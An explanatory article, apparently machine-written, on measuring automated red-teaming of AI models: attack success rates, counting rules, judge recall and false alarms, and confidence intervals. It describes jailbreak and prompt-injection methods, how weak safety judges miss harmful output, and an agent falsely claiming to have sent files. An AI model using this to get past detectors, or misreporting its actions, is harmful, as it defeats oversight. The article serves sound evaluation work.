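# Attack success rates, detector recall and the failure rates that stop an AI release

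## What an automated red-team test consists of

Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find out how it fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. The failures vary with the system. A chatbot may give instructions for making a weapon. An agent, meaning a model that can act through tools such as a browser or a mailbox, may forward private files to a stranger because a web page it read contained an order to do so.

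Red teams first worked by hand, and many still do. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) attributes the move to automated red teaming to the drawbacks of manual work, which is slow and expensive, needs skilled people, and leaves gaps that depend on who is on the team. In automated red teaming, programs write the attacks and a program decides which of them worked. The usual output is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals that the attacks reached under a stated procedure.

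### The loop

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, built an early automated red-team test at DeepMind. Their target was a chatbot that ran on a 280-billion-parameter language model. The same model, given a different prompt, wrote half a million questions, and the chatbot answered each one. A smaller model, which the team had trained to recognise offensive language in dialogue, marked 18,444 of the answers (3.7%) as offensive.

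Later tests keep this skeleton. Spelled out in full, with the release decision at the end, it has six parts:

1. A set of goals. A goal is one harmful outcome that the attacker tries to obtain. With the goals comes a success criterion, the written definition of what counts as a harmful outcome, as an ideal expert would apply it.
2. An attacker program, which turns a goal into attempts. An attempt is one try at a goal, and it ends in one response or one agent run.
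3. The target system: the model together with the filters, prompts and tools around it. Settings count too. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, include the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the temperature (the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words) in their definition of the target.
4. A judge, which reads the result of each attempt and returns a verdict of success or failure.
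5. A tally, which turns the verdicts into an ASR. If the attacker makes several attempts at each goal, somebody has to choose how they add up.
6. A release decision, which sets the tally against a release threshold.

The test is a loop because the judge's feedback goes back to the attacker. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), a study of attacks on working agents, the attacker program receives the record of each attempt and its outcome, and uses both to choose the next attempt. After this discovery phase, the study freezes the attack ideas and allows one attack on each held-out case, to measure how well the attacks carry over without further search.

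Agents also make the judge's task harder. A chatbot's harmful output is the text itself, so a judge can assess it by reading. With agents, *GreyZone* (2026), a study of commercial and open-source red-teaming services, notes that apparent compliance in the response doesn't prove that the action took place, and that effects elsewhere may not appear in the response. For example, an agent may say it has sent files when it hasn't, or send them without mentioning it. A judge for agents therefore needs the state of the mailbox or file system as well as the transcript.

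### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

Much red teaming aims to find failures rather than measure their rate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe it as a kind of "existence proof", in which the team produces an example of unforeseen bad behaviour and the developer fixes it. One reproducible transcript is enough to show that the system can fail in this way, but not how often it does. A team that finds nothing has even weaker grounds for concluding that the system cannot fail, since it may have had too little time or access. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that an absence of identified risks does not imply that the risks are low.

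To measure a failure rate rather than just find failures, testers must fix the population of goals, the attack procedure and the judging rule, and apply them to every case alike. In the DeepMind experiment, the rate depended heavily on the attack procedure. After Perez and colleagues trained the question-writing model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each offensive reply, its questions drew offensive replies from the same chatbot more than 40% of the time, up from 3.7%. In that run, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because training had converged on one line of questioning that worked. Each figure is therefore the chatbot's failure rate under one attacker, not its failure rate in general.

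Whoever decides on a release has to compare the new version with the old one and with a limit fixed in advance. A folder of bad transcripts doesn't allow either comparison. Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's laboratory, that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a model, and that regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as their main empirical evidence.

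### The two jobs of a verifier

A verifier is any procedure for deciding whether an input, output or action is harmful. It may be a human expert, but at scale it is nearly always a model. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) describes two common kinds: general language models prompted to act as judges, which are flexible but sensitive to the prompt's wording, and dedicated guardrail models, which are cheaper to run.

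A verifier acts as a judge in testing, where it decides whether an attempt succeeded, and as a detector in deployment, where it blocks or flags harmful use. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Know Thy Judge* that benchmarking, automated red teaming and live guardrails all depend on the same sort of model, so it is easy to apply an accuracy figure from one role to the other without noticing that errors have different consequences there.

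If a system gives a harmful response to 100 of 1,000 goals, a verifier that catches half of all harmful responses and never raises a false alarm will count 50 successful attacks when it acts as the judge. The reported ASR is then 5% when the true rate is 10%, so the system looks safer than it is. If the same verifier is instead built into the system as a detector, it blocks 50 harmful responses and the other 50 reach the user. Its misses then make the system itself less safe than it would be with a better detector.

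Suppose the developer uses this one verifier for both jobs. The 50 responses get past the detector because the verifier classifies them as harmless. The judge is the same program, so it also classifies them as harmless and counts no successes. The measured ASR is zero, even though 50 goals in 1,000 end in harm.

Eiras and colleagues ran four openly available safety judges on 100 responses, half of which human annotators had labelled harmful. ShieldGemma missed 50% of the harmful responses and WildGuard missed 2%. All four judges also wrongly flagged between 10% and 22% of the harmless responses. Such false alarms can inflate the ASR when they come from a judge, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports for some popular attacks, and they block legitimate users when they come from a detector.

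### Recall, precision and prevalence

Four counts describe any verifier's performance, one for each combination of verdict and truth. In *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guardrail models, PolyGuard-8B performed well, missing 9.58% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagging 9.11% of safe ones. To keep the numbers realistic, the example here rounds these rates to 10% and 9% and applies them to 100,000 prompts, of which 10,000 are harmful.

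| | Truly harmful | Truly harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 (true positives) | 8,100 (false positives) | 17,100 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 (false negatives) | 81,900 (true negatives) | 82,900 |
| Total | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful cases that the verifier flags (9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%). It is also called the true positive rate or, in medicine, sensitivity. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the verifier flags (8,100 out of 90,000, or 9%). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful (9,000 out of 17,100, or about 53%). Prevalence is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 10%.

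Recall and the false positive rate each come from a single column of the table, so a change in the mix of harmful and harmless cases leaves them alone. Precision comes from a row, which runs across both columns, and the mix matters a great deal. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the relation, which in the terms used here reads:

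precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

With recall at 90% and the false positive rate at 9% throughout, 100,000 prompts give the following.

| Prevalence | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 4,500 | 91% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 8,100 | 53% |
| 1% | 900 | 8,910 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 8,991 | 1% |

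Harmful examples often make up half of a verifier's test set, as they did in *Know Thy Judge*. A detector with 91% precision on such a set can still be wrong in 99 of every 100 flags it raises on ordinary traffic, where harmful examples are much rarer.

Recall means little without the false positive rate, because a verifier that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Most verifiers produce a score, and the operator picks the cut-off above which a case counts as harmful. Monaghan and colleagues give the example of a prostate cancer test that also depends on a cut-off. At one cut-off, it caught 489 of 499 cancers, a recall of 98%, but it also flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 men without cancer, a false positive rate of 84%. A stricter cut-off lowered the false positive rate to 43%, but recall fell to 72%. They treat recall as a stable property of a test at a given cut-off, which is reasonable for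 tumours but a poor assumption when someone chooses cases to get past the test.

### Sampling error

Even if the judge makes no errors, the measured attack success rate (ASR) comes from a sample. Srivastava and colleagues note that an ASR describes a single session and that a second run may not reproduce it. If each trial fails independently with the same probability p, the number of failures in n trials follows a binomial distribution, and a confidence interval gives the range of p consistent with the observed count. Over many repeated tests, 95% of the intervals calculated by a 95% method should contain the true rate.

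The textbook 95% confidence interval is the observed rate p̂ plus or minus 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n). It is unreliable at low rates and in small samples, which are typical of safety tests. If a test finds no failures, p̂ is zero and the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the system is certain to be safe. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that the method's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval contains every p for which the distance between p̂ and p is at most 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). Because the square root uses p instead of p̂, the interval still has width when p̂ is zero. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also settles on the Wilson interval for yes/no data.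 The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it is somewhat too wide.

In an example Kaur takes from the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, the model gave a response worse than a reference refusal on four of 328 test prompts, or 1.2%. The textbook formula gives an interval of 0.03% to 2.4% for the true rate. The Wilson interval is 0.5% to 3.1%, and the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Kaur reports, is 0.33% to 3.09%, or roughly one in 300 to one in 33.

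Recall is also a proportion, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same intervals to measures of this kind. WildGuard's 2% miss rate in *Know Thy Judge* is one miss among 50 harmful responses. The Wilson interval for that rate is 0.4% to 10.5%, so WildGuard's recall on such cases could be between about 90% and more than 99%.

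If none of n independent trials fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues explained it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons, who had been reporting series of operations without a death as proof of safety. If each trial fails with probability p, all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which that probability is 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

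The approximation is good even for small samples. At n = 20 it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%. A widely used public test set has 520 prompts. If none of them produces a harmful response, Kaur gives an exact bound of 0.57%, or one in 174. A bound of one in 1,000 requires about 3,000 trials without a harmful response. Eypasch and colleagues examined surgical series in which no patient lost a limb or died from a major vascular injury. Depending on the series, the data were still compatible with a rate of four in 1,000 or 12 in 100.

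The rule assumes that the judge catches every successful attack and that the trials are independent, and both assumptions often fail in red teaming. A clean result means only that the judge flagged nothing. If the judge has a recall of 50%, the bound on the true rate doubles, from 0.57% to about 1.15% for 520 prompts. The trials are often not independent because test prompts tend to come in families that share a template, and a model that refuses one prompt tends to refuse the rest of its family. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of ten and a modest correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 274 independent ones. An attacker that learns from feedback is a more extreme case. Kaur counts a hundred probes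 that each build on the one before as a single trial, and a second trial begins only when the whole campaign restarts from scratch.

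## What an attack success rate is a rate of

A confidence interval accounts for sampling error, but a reader also has to know what the rate measures. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary medical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. If the researchers had counted survivors after two years in the first group and after three in the second, nobody would accept that the new treatment was better, however many patients took part. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that red-teaming studies often make the same mistake by comparing ASRs that measure different things.

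### The quantity behind the number

An attack success rate (ASR) can be treated as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on three choices. The success criterion, s, takes a goal and a response and returns 1 if the response is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The goal distribution, D, sets which harmful goals are included and how often each appears. The attack conditions, C, cover what the attacker knows, what resources it has and what it may do, for example whether it can develop its attack on the target system or only on a different model.

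A tester has no direct access to s or D. In practice a judge stands in for s, and a finite list of prompts stands in for D. The tester also has to decide how several attempts at one goal add up. For a goal g drawn from D, and responses r₁, r₂ and so on to successive attempts, the two commonest rules are:

one-shot ASR = Pr[s(r₁, g) = 1]

ASR@N = Pr[s(rₖ, g) = 1 for at least one k from 1 to N]

One-shot ASR is the same as ASR@1. ASR@k is the share of goals achieved within k attempts, so the name "attack success rate" is misleading. If a tester makes 50 attempts at each of 100 goals and exactly one attempt per goal works, ASR@50 is 100%, although 98% of the attempts failed.

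Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates (ASRs). The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. If knowing both exactly would not support the claim that one system is safer, estimates of them can't support it either. The second, measurement validity, is that each ASR must measure the probability it is supposed to measure, so the judge must follow the success criterion and the prompts must represent the goals.

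A definition of harm can be precise without being sensible. A tester could define harm as any response that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it without error, but the result would have no bearing on safety. Most jailbreaking studies use a more reasonable definition, which equates safety with refusal. (A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse.) Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers increasingly question this definition.

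### One attempt against 392

Their main example of incoherence comes from a 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues, *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, which proposed an attack that varies the settings controlling how a model picks its words. On Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, an established attack that appends a computed string of characters to the request. They concluded that their method was more effective.

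The two figures follow different counting rules. For their own method, Huang and colleagues sampled 392 responses per goal, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge assessed that one. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of optimisation and then sampled a single response. The 0.89 is therefore close to an ASR@392, while the 0.31 is a one-shot ASR.

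If each attempt at a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If p is 1% and N is 392, that is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%, so a model that refuses a request 99 times out of 100 will almost certainly count as broken on that goal. This doesn't show that GCG is the better attack. To find out which is better, a tester could give GCG 392 tries too, using 392 of the 500 strings it produces as it runs.

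Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment with 49 responses per request under each setting. On the 13B model, one-shot ASR stayed at about 0.2 in nearly every setting, apart from those with the highest temperatures, but ASR@49 rose as the settings allowed more randomness. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above zero, and a small chance of success per attempt becomes much larger over 49 attempts.

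Two hypothetical models illustrate the effect. The first always complies with 20 goals out of 100 and never with the remaining 80. The second has a 20% chance of complying with any goal on any attempt. Both have a one-shot ASR of 20%, but over 49 attempts the first model's ASR stays at 20% while the second's rises above 99.9%. If attempts are independent and the one-shot ASR is a, these two cases are the extremes, and ASR@N lies between a and 1 − (1 − a)ᴺ. To narrow that range, or to forecast the rate at large N, a tester needs to know how the chance of success varies from goal to goal.

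The range can be wide even for small N. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon a rate of 5.7% for chemical misuse, which it labels as the chance of a break within one attempt. Over 15 independent attempts of the same kind, the rate could be anything from 5.7% to 59%. The tracker measures prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that the model reads, over 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that those results ran from 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. The 5.7% and the 2.3% are not directly comparable, because the first is an ASR@1 for chemical misuse and the second is an ASR@15 for prompt injection.

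### Repetition as a baseline

If repetition alone raises an ASR this much, an elaborate attack has to outperform repeated plain requests before its success can be credited to its design. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, a 2024 study by Chu and colleagues, compared 17 attack methods on eight models. An attack counted as successful on a request if any of about 50 attempts worked, but the baseline sent each unmodified request only once.

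Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline 50 attempts too. They sent Chu's 160 requests, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature and reached an ASR@50 of 0.83. The best attack in Chu's study had reached 0.88 on that model, and most of the others had stayed below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap doesn't measure what the best attack adds. The result also requires an attacker who can set the temperature, which many products don't allow. Even so, Chouldechova and colleagues have good reason to advise that anyone who reports a new attack by ASR@N should show that it beats N plain repetitions.

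Llama 2 dates from 2023, and none of these rates describes a current system, but the arithmetic applies to any system whose responses vary between attempts.

A tester can also pool attempts across different attacks instead of across repetitions of the same one. Suppose a tester has ten attacks, each of which works on a different tenth of the goals. If a goal counts as reached when any of the ten works, the ASR is 100%. If the tester reports the best single attack, the ASR is 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues found both quantities in the literature under the name "Top-1" ASR. The best single attack's rate is the relevant one for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on most harmful requests in a domain. In *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI uses the attack as its unit, counting how many distinct attacks each succeed on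 more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

An attack tuned on the same goals that the tester scores will also usually have a higher measured success rate than one developed on other goals or on another model.

### Requests that break no policy

An attack success rate may not be a valid measure if the test requests are not harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, ten for each of 16 categories. Sent once and unmodified, the requests succeeded 31% to 52% of the time, depending on the model. In some categories, such as adult content, the rate was between 80% and 94%. Rates like these could mean that the models were very unsafe or that the requests were not harmful.

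Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that a model could answer without violating the policies under a reasonable reading. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps, and another asked how adult websites charge for subscriptions.

They checked all ten requests in the political activities category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly violate the policy for one request and clearly not for two, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests began with "Can you", so a model could read them as questions about its abilities. When asked whether it could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups, Llama 3 replied that it could help and asked for details. Yet Chu and colleagues had reported that attacks in this category succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "despite OpenAI's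 explicit prohibition".

A larger sample of the same sort of requests wouldn't help, because it would only narrow the confidence interval around the rate at which the model answers mostly permissible questions.

The choice of goals also undermines comparisons between kinds of harm. If the hate speech requests are harder to refuse than the crime requests, a model will look weaker on hate speech whatever its real tendencies. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another. They make an exception when the requests in each category come from real users' traffic, since the two rates can then be fairly compared as measures of how often the system complies with each kind of harmful request in actual use.

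### Three sets of figures from 2026

The same difficulties arise with current models. In May, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reported single-turn and multi-turn rates for 15 closed models. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in the subject. In November, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reported a test of six models on requests for help with cyberattacks. Its writers work for Scale, which sells red teaming. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index that combines five evaluations into one score.

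| Figures | Denominator | Attempts | System tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conley and Chang, single-turn | 2,006 prompts per model | One prompt, one response | Model without a product's system prompt or filters | 2.19% to 64.91% |
| Conley and Chang, multi-turn | Attacks: 6,986 in 1,456 conversations, all models together | Attacker adapts over several turns | As above | 7.89% to 88.30% |
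| Oathout and colleagues | 1,849 prompts written by people | One turn per prompt | Model answering a single prompt | Under 1% to 44% |
| Artificial Analysis | Harmful requests for refusals, harmless requests for compliance | One verdict per request | Closed models through the developer's own service; open-weight models run locally without safety classifiers | Combined score |

Conley and Chang emphasise the gap between their single-prompt and multi-turn results. The attack success rate rose from 2.74% to 24.68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 18.10% to 73.35% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They conclude that single-turn results are a poor guide to how a model holds up against a persistent attacker. The change in the models' ranking between the two tests supports this conclusion, but the size of a gap is harder to interpret.

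Amazon's Nova Lite showed the opposite pattern, with an attack success rate of about 64% on single prompts and 29% in multi-turn attacks. If the multi-turn test had only added turns to the same prompts, the extra chances could not have caused this drop. The two tests must therefore differ in more than the number of turns, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of persistence alone. Conley and Chang recommend a manual review for any model with a gap of more than 15 points. That threshold is a reasonable trigger for a review, provided the reviewer doesn't treat the 15 points as a measure of risk.

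A multi-turn success rate also depends on whether it counts attacks or conversations. Conley and Chang count attacks, and a conversation contains 4.8 of them on average. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 11.16% of attacks. If the failures were concentrated in as few conversations as possible, about 11% of conversations contained one. If each failure was in a different conversation, about 54% did. A company that wants to know how often a persistent user gets something harmful needs the rate per conversation, which can't be calculated from the rate per attack alone.

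Conley and Chang's prompts are also harder than ordinary traffic, since they deliberately included prompts with high success rates. They warn against reading the results as real-world frequencies. The same caution applies to their rates by topic, which run from 3.70% for bomb threats (54 attacks) to 61.33% for murder (75 attacks). Without a check that the two sets were equally difficult, these figures don't show that models guard better against bomb threats than against murder.

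The Cisco rates also don't apply to finished products, which usually add a system prompt and filters. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says that such guardrails reduce the risk but do not eliminate it. That is plausible, but a product's failure rate depends on the size of the reduction, which remains unknown.

Scale's figures, like Cisco's single-turn rates, are shares of single prompts, but the two sets of tests differ in their goals and success criteria. Oathout and colleagues cover only cyber misuse, across eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. They used a language model as the judge and counted a response as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on. One open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) produced violations on 44%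 of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%, or at most 18 violations each in 1,849 prompts.

A vague account of how ransomware works would not meet that criterion, but a judge that looked only for refusals might count it as a failure. The violation rate also combines findings of different severity without showing how many there were of each. In Scale's scheme for grading individual findings, a working vulnerability scanner is rated medium if the user asked to check their own code and critical if the user named a target.

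Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, because attackers use it that way. They also score a conversation as a whole, so three harmless-looking answers count as a failure if together they make a working tool. Single-turn prompts can't reveal that kind of failure. The figure of under 1% therefore doesn't estimate how the same models would behave as agents or over a long conversation.

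The Safety Index is a weighted score rather than an ASR. Artificial Analysis combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives refusals more weight. If the index left out the harmless requests, a model that refused everything would get the top score. One of the five evaluations is a version of FORTRESS, which Scale Labs describes as pairing every adversarial prompt with a harmless counterpart.

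The combined score makes sense for a buyer who wants a model that is both safe and useful, but it hides the failure rate. Suppose the score were a weighted average in which refusals counted double. A model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 80, as would one that refused 75% and answered 90%. Yet the first model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and the second 25%. A release threshold for harmful responses should therefore be set on the refusal rate alone.

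The index also tests closed and open-weight models under different conditions. Closed models run with whatever protection the developer's own service provides, while open-weight models run without safety classifiers, a kind of detector. Artificial Analysis says it wants to simulate what a motivated actor would meet, and the choice fits that aim, since someone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers off. But a better score for closed models doesn't show that the models themselves have learned to refuse better, because a filter may account for the difference. An open-weight model's score is also little guide to how it would perform if a company deployed it behind filters. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out manipulation, bias and privacy, so a high score is no evidence about those.

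### Comparing a system with its earlier self

Most of these objections concern comparisons across tests, so a developer who runs one fixed test on successive versions of one system avoids many of them. The goals, the attack, the number of attempts and the counting rule are the same each time, so none of them can explain a change in the rate. Even with an imperfect judge, the developer can tell whether the rate rose or fell, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same.

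One comparison in Conley and Chang's data comes close to this ideal. xAI offers Grok 4.1 Fast with and without a reasoning mode, and the team tested both using the same procedure. The multi-turn rate was 43.47% with reasoning and 88.30% without it, and the single-turn rate was 23.98% with reasoning and 34.15% without it. The absolute levels depend on Cisco's choice of prompts, but a difference this large is useful to anyone choosing between the two settings. It also shows why a tracking test must record every setting, because a change of default could look like an improvement in the model.

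Noise is the main problem with small changes. Conley and Chang suggest holding a release for review if the ASR rises by more than three points in any of the three attack procedures or three content types with the highest rates. They chose three points because it exceeds ±2.11 points, the widest 95% margin among their single-turn results. But that is the margin on a single rate measured on 2,006 prompts. The margin on the difference between two such rates measured independently is √2 times as wide, or almost exactly three points.

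Each procedure or content type also covers only some of the prompts. With 200 prompts and a rate of 30%, the margin on one rate is already ±6.4 points, so a three-point rule would often delay a release in which nothing had changed. A developer can reduce the noise by running the same prompts on both versions and counting how many verdicts changed in each direction.

A fixed test also becomes less informative over time. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a team that reruns an established benchmark on a new version without knowing that coworkers had added the benchmark to the training data. The procedure is the same, but the second result no longer measures what the first one did. Similarly, when developers defend against the particular attacks in a test, the ASR falls for those attacks but may not fall for others. A developer can keep the old test to compare versions and add a new one.

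A valid comparison sometimes requires different procedures. To compare toxic speech in English and French, testers need one definition of toxic speech but separate prompts and judges for each language.

### The facts an ASR needs beside it

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that testers define the quantity first, check that the prompts fit the success criterion, and report the judge's accuracy separately for each target and attack. Together with the problems in the 2026 figures, their advice leads to the following list for anyone who publishes an ASR:

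1. The success criterion in writing, with rulings on borderline responses and the level of severity that counts.
2. The number and origin of the goals, whether the testers selected them for difficulty, and who checked that compliance would be harmful.
3. The unit in the denominator: goals, prompts, attacks or conversations.
4. The number of attempts per goal, the rule for combining them, and whether a further turn in a conversation counts as a new attempt.
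5. The attacker's knowledge, budget and feedback, and whether it developed its attacks on the same goals and the same target.
6. The exact target: model version, date, system prompt, temperature, reasoning mode, tools and filters. Language and type of input belong here as well, since *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) found that safety results varied with both.
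7. The judge, with its error rates on this target and under this attack.
8. A confidence interval that allows for related prompts.
9. A log of the verdict on every attempt, from which others can recompute the rate under a different counting rule. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case study because the existing logs did not contain enough detail.

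## When the judge is wrong

A judge's misses lower the measured attack success rate (ASR), and its false alarms raise it. A tester who knows how often the judge makes each error can use simple algebra to predict the measured ASR from the true rate, or to estimate the true rate from the measured ASR.

### From the true rate to the reported rate and back

Suppose a tester makes one attempt per goal, and a share α of the responses is truly harmful. The judge flags a harmful response with probability R, its recall, and a harmless one with probability F, its false positive rate. The flagged responses come from both groups, so Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as a sum of two terms:

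expected ASR = R × α + F × (1 − α)

If 2% of a system's responses are harmful, a judge with a recall (R) of 90% and a false positive rate (F) of 9% will report about 10.6%, five times too many. If 80% are harmful, it will report about 74%, which is too few. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out where false alarms and missed harmful responses cancel. This happens when the true rate of harmful responses, α, equals F / (F + 1 − R), or 47% for this judge. Most systems near release fail far less often than that, so false alarms will outnumber misses and a judge like this one will overstate their failure rates.

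Solving the equation for α gives

estimated true rate = (ASR − F) / (R − F)

For the first system above, that is (10.6 − 9) / (90 − 9), or 2%. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states that the estimator requires recall to exceed the false positive rate, which means the judge must do better than guessing. To find R and F, a tester needs a calibration set of responses that both people and the judge have labelled.

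### Four judges, 596 responses

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on the same 596 responses from HarmBench, a public red-teaming benchmark. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, a model trained for this task. The other three were small general language models given a short prompt asking for a yes or no answer.

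Gao publishes each judge's precision, recall and accuracy, but not the number of harmful responses. Qwen2.5-7B correctly flagged 47 harmful responses and had a recall of 17.4%, so there were about 47 / 0.174 = 270 harmful responses, or 45% of the 596 responses. The other judges' figures give the same total. The recall figures in the table are Gao's, and the rest were calculated from Gao's published values.

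| Judge | Recall | False positive rate | Responses flagged | Reported ASR | ASR × precision | Full inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 16.0% | 315 | 53% | 44% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 12.6% | 216 | 36% | 29% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 0.9% | 50 | 8.4% | 7.9% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 0.6% | 18 | 3.0% | 2.7% | 45% |

The reported ASR therefore ranges from 3% to 53% on identical responses. Gao didn't tune the prompts for the three general models and left large commercial judges for later work, so the low recall may be a poor guide to how a current frontier model would perform in the same role.

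Gao recommends multiplying the reported ASR by the judge's precision. The product is the share of all responses that are both flagged and harmful, which equals recall times the true ASR (R × α). The correction therefore removes false alarms but doesn't account for misses. That is nearly enough for the classifier, which misses few harmful responses. For Qwen2.5-7B, it changes the ASR from 8.4% to 7.9% when the true rate is 45%, and Gao acknowledges that it doesn't correct for low recall. Dividing the product by recall would correct for the misses.

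Precision falls as successful attacks become rarer, so a precision measured on one system also doesn't carry over to a safer one. If the HarmBench classifier kept its error rates on a system with a true rate of 5%, the measured rate would be about 20%. Multiplying that by the old precision of 83.5% gives 17%, while correcting for both false positives and false negatives gives 5%. Gao avoids this error by asking for human labels on a subset of the same data.

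The last column had to come out at 45%, even for a terrible judge. The recall and false positive rates were measured on the same 596 responses that the inversion corrects, so the algebra returns the share of those responses that are harmful. A new attack or target model can change R and F, and the inversion is then no longer guaranteed to give the correct share.

### Dividing by a small number

The correction divides by R − F, known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless responses equally often. At J = 0.1, an error of one point in the reported ASR changes the corrected estimate by ten points. At J = 0, the reported ASR equals F whatever the true rate is, so the true rate can't be recovered from the judge's verdicts.

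Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected estimate. For n test responses and a calibration set with m₁ harmful and m₀ harmless responses, it is approximately

[ASR × (1 − ASR) / n + (1 − α)² × F(1 − F) / m₀ + α² × R(1 − R) / m₁] / (R − F)²

The first term is the sampling error in the test. The other two come from not knowing F and R exactly, and adding test prompts doesn't reduce them. Suppose a tester used Gao's labels to correct the ASR on 1,000 new responses with the same true rate of 45%. By this formula, the 95% margin would be about ±5 points for the HarmBench classifier, ±8 for Phi-3.5-mini, ±17 for Qwen2.5-7B and ±32 for Qwen2.5-3B. With Qwen2.5-3B, the estimate would range from roughly 13% to 77%, which is of very little use in deciding on a release.

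When failures are rare, α² is close to zero and (1 − α)² is close to 1, so the uncertainty in the false positive rate, F, matters most. Suppose a judge with 90% recall raised false alarms on three of 300 harmless calibration responses, and the ASR measured with it is 2%. F is then estimated at 1%, and the corrected rate is 1.1%. But the Wilson interval for F runs from 0.3% to 2.9%. At the lower end the corrected rate is 1.9%. At the upper end it is negative, which testers report as zero, so false alarms could account for the whole measured ASR. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then using the remaining labels on whichever type of response, harmful or harmless, contributes more to the uncertainty. For a system that rarely fails, that will usually mean labelling many harmless responses.

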